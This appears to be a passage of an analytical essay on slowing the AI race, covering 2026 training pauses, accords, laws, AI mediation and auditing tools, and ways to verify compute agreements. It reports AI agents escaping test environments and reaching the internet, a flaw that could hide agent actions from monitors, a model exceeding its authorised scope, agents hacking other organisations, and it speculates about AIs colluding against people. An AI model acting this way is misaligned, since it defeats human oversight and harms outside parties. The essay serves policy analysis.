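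But OpenAI didn't stop competing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. At the August briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, still spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance".

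A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

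OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two groups said they had not verified this.

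OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best example of the market and company policy working together. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI found the fault before selling the product. But shelving a release is much easier than halting research, because the company keeps the model and whatever it learned by building it.

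Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar response. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outsiders' tests of hacking ability. Like most of OpenAI's pauses, these came after the company's own models had broken into other organisations' systems. A developer whose models do this faces lawsuits and embarrassment whatever its competitors do, so it has a selfish reason to stop until it has fixed the fault.

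In Li Gan's main scenario, a common rule slowed development by 51 months. OpenAI's two training pauses, which total 25 days, and Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model are tiny by comparison. These short pauses don't prove that the companies would refuse longer ones, since the repairs may have been quick. But 2026 provides good evidence that companies will stop to repair a known fault, and hardly any that a company will give up its position in the race.

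### Promises a company can rewrite

OpenAI says it will slow or stop development whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk that it can't guard against. Anthropic once went further, pledging in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

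Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because pausing while a rival is determined to race may make nobody safer, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But close competitors are the most tempted to skimp on safety, and a policy of pausing only when ahead won't get two evenly matched companies to slow down. The revision is also a reason to be wary of relying on company policy in general, because Anthropic set out to move its rivals towards safer practice and still withdrew a promise that competition had made hard to keep.

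The company was more careful that summer than its new policy might suggest. In August it paused some training, although in February it had given itself more freedom to continue. One explanation is that fixing faulty test environments hurts a company much less than falling behind. The February revision deals with a harder case, in which a company doesn't yet know how to make a model safe or how long it will need to find out.

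Companies could try to bind each other to a joint slowdown, but American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict production together, and the Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks whether it might obstruct such an agreement. Askell and her colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing. That is easier to argue for shared testing standards than for an agreement to release fewer or weaker models, which looks much more like a cartel. The Tribune's article also objects that companies that profit from AI shouldn't alone decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

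### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Its terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House issued an executive order the same day, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

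The accord got its first deadlines in December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. These measures are useful, and an auditor may notice problems a company would prefer to overlook. But each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments don't limit how fast it may develop AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

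The government already has more influence over developers than the word "voluntary" implies. The White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing new models, which Zvi describes as effectively mandatory. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the administration made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. That condition is similar to the licensing threat that worked on Cruise. But the limits also meant that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself against the attack, so it used Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, which Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. An accident can therefore mobilise opponents of regulation as well as regulators.

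Of the rules discussed here, the accord comes closest to a default solution. Embarrassing incidents had alarmed the public, and both the government and the companies had reasons of their own to respond. But Amodei's essay and the employees' letter came before the accord, and outside auditors are useful only if some of them know how to examine an AI model. People worried about AI risk founded METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI called on after the Hugging Face attack.

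### Laws with penalties

In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* observed that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Public opinion may eventually change this in the United States. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll asked a different question. Trump replied to such concerns in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Democrats, who were more worried than Republicans in the polls that compared them, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), but Trump could still veto what they pass. If Amodei was right in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be only six to twelve months away, a law passed under the next president could come too late.

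Some states have moved faster. California has created enforceable duties for AI developers, and other states are following, according to the Tribune. Illinois now has an audit law, which gives audits a legal basis that the White House accord lacks. Laws like these result partly from campaigning, not just from accidents. Encode and other campaign groups sponsored California's 2025 law, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill whose sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Illinois could build on several years of such campaigning elsewhere, so its law was not purely a default response.

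The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also make them restrict or withdraw a model. A company with a turnover of $50 billion therefore risks a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which wouldn't persuade it to buy the $3 billion precaution in the earlier example, but the threat of losing the European market might. Askell and her colleagues worried that companies would escape national rules by moving abroad. The Act makes that harder because it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

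The EU can also delay its rules under pressure. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

The Commission began drafting the Act before most people had heard of large language models, so the EU would probably have regulated AI in some form whatever campaigners did. But its first proposal, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, was among those who pressed for such rules, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 made them much easier to argue for. Without any campaign, the EU might still have added them, but probably later, and perhaps only after an accident.

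## Whether more capable AI will make coordination easy

Rivals often fail to agree because their negotiators have little time, hide what they would accept, can't inspect each other's secrets and don't trust each other's promises. More capable AI could help with all of these. Companies will also build some of the necessary software for profit, so advances in AI might end the race to develop it without anyone having planned that.

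Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes six coordination tools, including AI negotiators, arbitrators and inspectors. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, thinks such tools are so useful that someone will almost inevitably build them. It also thinks developers may be unable to avoid a dangerous race without them.

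### Cheaper bargaining

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each side tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates then negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which searches for a deal that everyone would accept. This could help with a treaty on AI, which might have to settle limits on training, access to chips, inspections and benefit sharing all at once. Human negotiators can explore only a few of the possible combinations of these terms.

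Negotiators also hold back information that would weaken their position, even when revealing it would make a deal possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI delegates could discuss this information freely, then report only the deal and forget everything else.

But a delegate can still lie. Suppose two countries plan to share a data centre under a treaty. Country A would accept as little as 40 per cent of the computing power, and Country B would let A have up to 60 per cent. If both tell the truth, a mediator that splits the difference gives A 50 per cent. If only A lies, claiming to need 58 per cent, it gets 59. But if B also lies and says it can spare only 42 per cent, the mediator finds no overlap and the deal fails. Forethought acknowledges that, according to impossibility theorems, a mediator can't always remove the temptation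 to lie without giving up many good deals, but it hopes for mediators that make lying rarely worthwhile.

Forethought also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate serve its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. People can already try automated negotiation on lower-stakes questions, such as the temperature of an office.

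Even a perfect negotiator might not do much about the AI race. The US Treasury's reason for not pausing AI development was that China wouldn't pause, which is a concern about trust. Faster talks won't help unless they also give each side a reason to trust the other.

### What the Habermas Machine showed

The best-known experiment on AI mediation tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports results from 5,734 participants. They lived in the UK and discussed topics such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

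Small groups considered yes-or-no questions, such as whether voting should be compulsory. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, each person rated their agreement and wrote three to ten sentences explaining their rating. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings like votes in an election to pick the best drafts. The group then ranked those drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write new drafts. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

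Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, and rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after only sharing their opinions, according to the study's summary in *Science* (Tessler 2024). The researchers also tested the system on a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK's demographics.

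In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. They also report that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions gave minorities extra weight.

A 56 per cent preference is a modest advantage over human mediators. The machine's speed may matter more, since it wrote statements in seconds while people took minutes. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on allocating donor kidneys in the US, which led to a better system but took 20 years. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a newer mediator might do better.

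The experiment is still weak evidence about rivals in a race, because participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement and had nothing to gain by breaking it later. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to understand or respect each other more, so the machine may only have found wording that hid their differences. Such wording would be dangerous in a treaty, because the sides could sign the same sentence while expecting different things of each other. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues more generally that designing a mediator to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

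Later work has tried to save people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate for them. This would allow much larger discussions, but people would have to trust their representatives to speak for them accurately.

### Inspection without disclosure

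Inspection could build more trust than mediation could. A laboratory that has slowed down may be unable to prove it without showing a rival its research. Forethought suggests that the two could hire an AI auditor together and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor would read all of the laboratory's data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers to both sides, along with whether anyone had tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operators would delete the laboratory's data from the auditor's servers.

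If an auditor reported a breach within days, a company would have little time to build the kind of secret lead that can end pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

However, the laboratory could feed the auditor false records, or run it in a fake environment while the real work went on elsewhere. Forethought therefore suggests that researchers start by building systems that can detect when their environment is fake. It considers the really useful auditors technically difficult to build, and expects legal and financial audits to come first. Another problem is that the most capable models come from the companies and countries that would need inspecting. China is unlikely to give an American model access to its secrets unless it can rule out that the model has a hidden loyalty. Inspectors could reduce their dependence on such a model by checking chips and training runs directly.

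MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI that enforces agreements. Two countries could build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies, in a way each could verify, or give a neutral "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. This might solve even a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side could cheat after signing. But each country would need to be sure that the other's army would obey the treaty even if its generals ordered it not to, and nobody can yet verify that an AI system would do this.

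### Merging instead of trading

If AI systems could prove what they intended to do, they might not need treaties. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which means managing a larger organisation. Dai thought merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. The AIs would jointly build a third AI and give it all their assets. Its goal would be a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which assign each possible outcome a number for how much an AI values it.

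A merger could let rivals make agreements they couldn't otherwise enforce. Suppose A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against B. They could avoid the damage by drawing lots, with B having a 20 per cent chance of winning the draw. But if B won, A could attack anyway, and B would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the war. B's overall chance would be 4 per cent, so it would refuse to draw lots. If both instead handed everything to a new AI that gave A's goals a weight of 80 per cent and B's 20 per cent, neither would have an army left to break the agreement.

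Dai thought that if AIs built a new AI together, each would only have to check the new AI's goals while they were building it, which seemed much easier than checking what code an existing AI was running. He suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Today's AI systems are a long way from this. Developers train them instead of writing out their goals, and it isn't clear that the systems have anything as tidy as a utility function. Reading another system's code would reveal about as much about its goals as a brain scan reveals about a person's. An AI clever enough to prove that it is honest might also be able to fake the proof, or to keep a secret copy of itself outside the merger. AIs that can copy themselves may also be harder to punish than people.

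More advanced AIs might overcome these problems. They could train a joint successor to pursue a compromise without writing down a utility function. Designers can also try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and competition may favour those that cooperate well. These are good reasons to think that AI systems could eventually coordinate much better than people. They provide little evidence about the first systems capable of automating AI research, which might coordinate only slightly better than today's models.

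Coordination may become easy sooner among copies of one AI. Dai's later essay, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, points out that the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, which limits the size of companies. Copies of an AGI that were all loyal to one person could avoid much of this cost, even without utility functions, so companies could grow far larger. But coordination within each company would make rivals stronger without giving them any reason to trust each other. If it left fewer developers in the race, the race might be safer, as in Gan's model, but those developers would also have more power over everyone else.

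### Torges's toy model

AI systems that bargain well may still fail to reach agreement. In a 2021 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stefan Torges compares this problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, but they came close to it anyway. Torges doubts that greater intelligence would have guaranteed a peaceful result, because there can be several reasonable agreements and no purely rational way to choose between them.

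People also disagree about what is reasonable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Torges cites research in which the average offer was usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems trained by different companies might also learn different ideas of fairness. If two such systems each had a policy of rejecting unfair offers to avoid being exploited, they might fight over a deal that both owners would have accepted.

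Developers could prevent this by agreeing on compatible designs in advance. To see whether they would by default, Torges imagines two developers who understand the problem, know how to solve it and can coordinate with almost no effort or expense. He compares them to two friends who want to go to a concert together, although one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Table 7 shows the developers' choice with invented numbers.

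**Table 7. Choosing compatible designs**

| | B uses Design 1 | B uses Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses Design 1** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Design 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does best by matching the other, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement. But A prefers Design 1 and B prefers Design 2. Both can defend their preference, since Design 1 has the higher total and Design 2 is more equal.

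The result depends on the order in which they choose. If A commits to Design 1 first and B sees this, B will follow, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. If they choose at the same time, they may fail to match. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite two thirds of the time, and their designs clash in five cases out of nine. A gets 1.33 on average and B gets 0.67, so each does worse than if both had chosen the design it likes less.

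Repeated choices don't guarantee success either. Suppose A is using Design 1. B can refuse to match it, losing 1 in this round, hoping that A will give in and B will gain an extra 1 in every later round. A has a similar reason to hold out. The standoff may be tolerable if it means that two products work badly together, but not if it could start a war.

Torges thinks a close race is most like choosing at the same time, because each developer may settle on a design before seeing the other's. Successive releases are more like repeated choices. Coordination is nearly guaranteed only if one developer is clearly ahead, in which case it might be able to dominate the others anyway. He concludes that coordination isn't assured even when the developers understand the problem, and is less likely when they don't.

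The model is very simple, and Torges offers it only as a first attempt. Real developers can talk for months before they choose. He also gives a good reason to think developers would find it easier to agree than their AI systems would. Developers don't yet know which design will favour them, while more capable AI systems might know exactly which of them would benefit. If each developer thinks it is equally likely to end up in A's position or B's, Design 1 is worth 2.5 to both and Design 2 is worth 2, so they both prefer Design 1.

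Leaving the problem to more capable AI systems has a serious drawback, because they would need a rule for settling disputes about what is fair, and each possible rule would favour one of them. Torges accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to find a rule they could all tolerate, but he sees no guarantee that training will make them that reasonable.

Developers could avoid the problem by building one system together, much as Dai's AIs would. Torges thinks this would probably be better for the world, but he knows of no rivals that merged to solve a coordination problem. Rivals usually agree on common standards instead, which are cheaper to administer.

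### Better tools for rivals and conspirators

AI that helps people make agreements can also help them take advantage of each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI strategists that could play opponents off against one another, find loopholes and collect material for blackmail. Technology that enforces treaties could also enforce threats. A country could irrevocably commit itself to retaliate if attacked, which might deter an attack but would leave no room to back down after a mistake. If two countries each bound themselves to accept no less than 60 per cent of a resource, they could not agree on how to divide it.

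Forethought warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the public, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. Confidential tools are especially risky. An auditor that lets two companies confirm they have both slowed down could also let them confirm they have both raised prices. Forethought still thinks careful projects would do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use the tools to resist such plots, but it calls this an open question.

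Agreements between AI systems might also leave people out. In the 1880s, rival European powers agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting the people who lived there. AIs with different goals might likewise find that they could all gain at humanity's expense. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face was an early sign that AI systems can work together in ways their developers don't want.

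An AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals is a poor partner for a merger with another AI, because its owners might later undo the agreement. If AIs that can merge outcompete those that can't, developers may be tempted to give up some of this control. Better coordination between AI systems is therefore good for people only if the systems act on people's behalf.

### Decisions that come before the help

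Some people who expect superintelligence think everything else can wait until researchers have made it safe, because it could then solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, since there is little point in spending years looking for a drug by hand if AI will soon find it in a week. But they argue that other decisions will come before superintelligence can help. For example, people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and they would then control a later superintelligence.

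Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could promise now that whichever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of it. Once a country has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to share. Better AI forecasts could end this opportunity even earlier by revealing the likely winner. The promise would also have to bind the winner, and the technology that might make that possible could arrive too late.

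People and institutions may be too slow even with good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They imagine the last century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the US would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would always speed this up dramatically. In 2025, they also noted that American and British officials doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best public AI models.

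The most useful tools also depend on progress in AI safety. A government can't rely on an AI to inspect a rival or enforce a treaty unless it knows the AI will do the job faithfully. But if developers already knew how to make very capable AI trustworthy, they would have much less reason to slow down. Less capable tools avoid some of this difficulty because people can check their work. For example, diplomats can review the proposals an AI mediator drafts, so they don't need to trust it as much.

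These simpler tools could arrive in time. Forethought thinks that current models could already support fast group facilitation, and that businesses have good reasons to pay for quicker negotiation and arbitration. It expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly, and doubts that commercial incentives alone will produce confidential monitoring, which is expensive to develop and benefits many people who wouldn't pay for it. Yet a treaty to slow the race would depend on diplomats and monitoring. If the market delivers tools for diplomacy and monitoring only after AI does most AI research, they will miss the period when Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a few months to be decisive.

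## The case for deliberate work on trust and verification

If markets will supply tools for diplomacy and monitoring too late, people who want an agreement must build the tools themselves or manage without them. Katja Grace suspects that the most influential of these people could manage well enough if they tried. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk to humanity, yet keep racing to build it. If the four decided together to pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to verify and police the agreement. They would also need Xi Jinping, but Grace sees no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk, that he would build AI however dangerous it was to China, or that they have nothing he wants. She doesn't feel that the four are "bringing their A game", even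 though one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

Grace had made a broader case in December 2022, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down without looking into it. She also argued that societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as human genetic modification, sometimes without any agreement between countries.

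Her 2026 post is mostly questions, but they are fair questions for people who call coordination impossible and have barely attempted it. The post probably overstates what the four could do. A chief executive who stopped might lose his investors or his job, and none of the four can commit a government. Even if they all agreed to pause, each would need a way to check whether the others had paused.

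### What employees and executives asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think the world lacks the means to slow AI development, even if its leaders want to. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

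The US government could already hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But nobody had a way to slow all the leading developers at once, so the employees asked Washington to help develop one. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change speed yet. Someone who intended to keep racing could sign, so the signatures are better evidence of worry than of willingness to slow down.

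Amodei went further in September. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so Amodei thinks researchers would now learn a great deal from extra time. His plan has three steps:

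1. Every leading AI company admits outside evaluators and gives them the kind of access employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

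Only the first step drew a specific pledge from a rival. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a model from escaping during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

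Within two days of the essay, all four men Grace named had publicly favoured a slower pace. She was right that they could agree easily, at least on a general statement. But none of them committed his company to a particular speed, and Musk's remark suggests that some of the will to slow down is missing, as well as the tools. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

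### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic began the first step in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received office space, company laptops and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove some material, such as customer data and details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

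Evaluators with this access can check whether a company trains, tests and guards its models as it claims. They might also shorten the time a company can hide new capabilities from its rivals, which makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and calls the arrangement a pilot.

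Evaluators may not see all of those documents either. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the companies are protecting their intellectual property by giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

Evaluators also have no power to punish. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough to get a fault fixed, but it can't stop a training run.

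The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* doubts that the evaluators are independent. It reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also says that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that its findings are biased. But the ties could make a rival, or the Chinese government, less likely to believe a favourable report.

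### How much assurance is enough

Inspectors can change a rival's decision without catching every violation. In the earlier stag hunt, joint slowing is worth 3 to each developer, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and slowing alone −4. Developer A should slow down only if it is more than five sixths (about 83 per cent) confident that B will too. If A is only 70 per cent confident, slowing is worth 0.9 to A and racing is worth 1.7, so A races.

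Now suppose inspectors visit B before A decides. They never wrongly accuse a developer of racing, and they catch one that is racing 60 per cent of the time. In 100 cases, B would be slowing in 70 and would get a clean report in all of them. It would be racing in the other 30 and would get a clean report in 12. So 70 of the 82 clean reports, or 85 per cent, would be correct. A clean report therefore gives A just enough confidence to slow down, even though the inspectors miss 40 per cent of violations.

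Verification can also help by limiting the damage from a breach. If A would discover B's cheating early enough to catch up, A's payoff from being left behind might be −1 instead of −4. The confidence A needs in B then falls to two thirds, so A slows down even if it is only 70 per cent confident. Table 8 shows how good the inspectors must be at different levels of trust.

**Table 8. Share of violations that inspectors must catch for a clean report to persuade A**

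| A's confidence in B before the inspection | If being left behind is worth −4 | If being left behind is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53% | 0% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 88% |

Crude inspections can therefore be enough for rivals who already trust each other somewhat, while rivals who expect the worst need nearly perfect ones. This is a reason to work on trust as well as on sensors. Officials who know each other and have kept smaller promises can start with more trust, which puts them in a higher row of the table.

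False alarms make inspections less useful. Suppose the inspectors in the first example also accuse an honest B 20 per cent of the time. A clean report then raises A's confidence only to 82 per cent, which is slightly too low. Worse, a bad report on an honest B will lead to a race that neither side wanted. B also has to decide whether to trust A, so inspectors must check A as well.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

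The most detailed account of how countries could check on each other comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not undergone formal peer review. They consider AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each country would declare its large data centres and what it used them for, and inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

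- Did the data centres do the work that the country declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the same data centres also do work that the country left out?
- Does the country have other chips that it didn't declare?

A sensible cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would find a secret data centre 90 per cent of the time, but secret work in a known data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the cheat will use a known one. The system will then catch only about 30 per cent of violations, even if satellite photographs are good enough to reveal almost every secret data centre.

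Inspectors could confirm what a training run did by repeating part of it. The developer would hand over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at various stages. A small group of computers that both sides had examined and secured would rerun selected stretches of the training and check that the results matched. Meters in the data centre would record power use, and inspectors could use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done in total. If the declared work accounted for much less than that, the chips must have done something else. The secure computers could protect the developer's secrets by releasing only a verdict, such as pass or fail.

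The estimate of total computing will have a margin of error. If that margin is 5 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a country could hide the work of 5,000 chips. A developer might also write code or data designed to fool the partial rerun.

Inspectors could instead attach devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or rely on security features inside the chips that record what each one runs. Both could reveal more than a power meter does, but only if the other side hasn't tampered with them. A country may have good reason to distrust a chip that its rival designed or manufactured. Whistleblowers and interviews could also expose a violation of any kind. Table 9 compares the six approaches that Baker and his colleagues consider most promising.

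**Table 9. Six ways to check compliance**

| Method | What it can reveal | What it may miss | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Tampering, or flaws that a supplier hid | Serious unsolved problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared work | Work on chips that have no tap | The strongest versions need new hardware |
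| Power meters and partial reruns | False declarations and unexplained computing | Work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know and will report | Projects with few and loyal staff | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Nearly ready |
| Intelligence agencies | Secret sites and plans | Hard to predict | In use, but other countries may not believe the findings |

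Staff are probably a weaker check on an authoritarian government, which can intimidate potential whistleblowers and their families. An agreement that relied on staff might expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones.

None of these methods directly measures how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei suggests modelling a speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside could tell the two apart, but they would still have to judge how much a training run sped up later research, and a country could disagree in good faith. A cap on the computing used in training would be easier to check, though a developer with better algorithms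 could achieve more within it.

A complete stop is easier still to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to accept inspectors and continuous monitoring of all the chips in their declared data centres. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the country would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This needs little new technology, but it would be extremely expensive for anyone who uses the chips for ordinary work. The pacing that Amodei prefers to a pause would therefore cost less but be much harder to verify.

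### Building the tools before governments want them

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way round every difficulty they identified, including attempts to cheat, but they expect countries to be able to defeat the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Someone has to design suitable sensors, build computers that both sides can trust, and pay skilled attackers to look for weaknesses. Companies could then test the equipment in their own data centres. In one small trial, the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential information.

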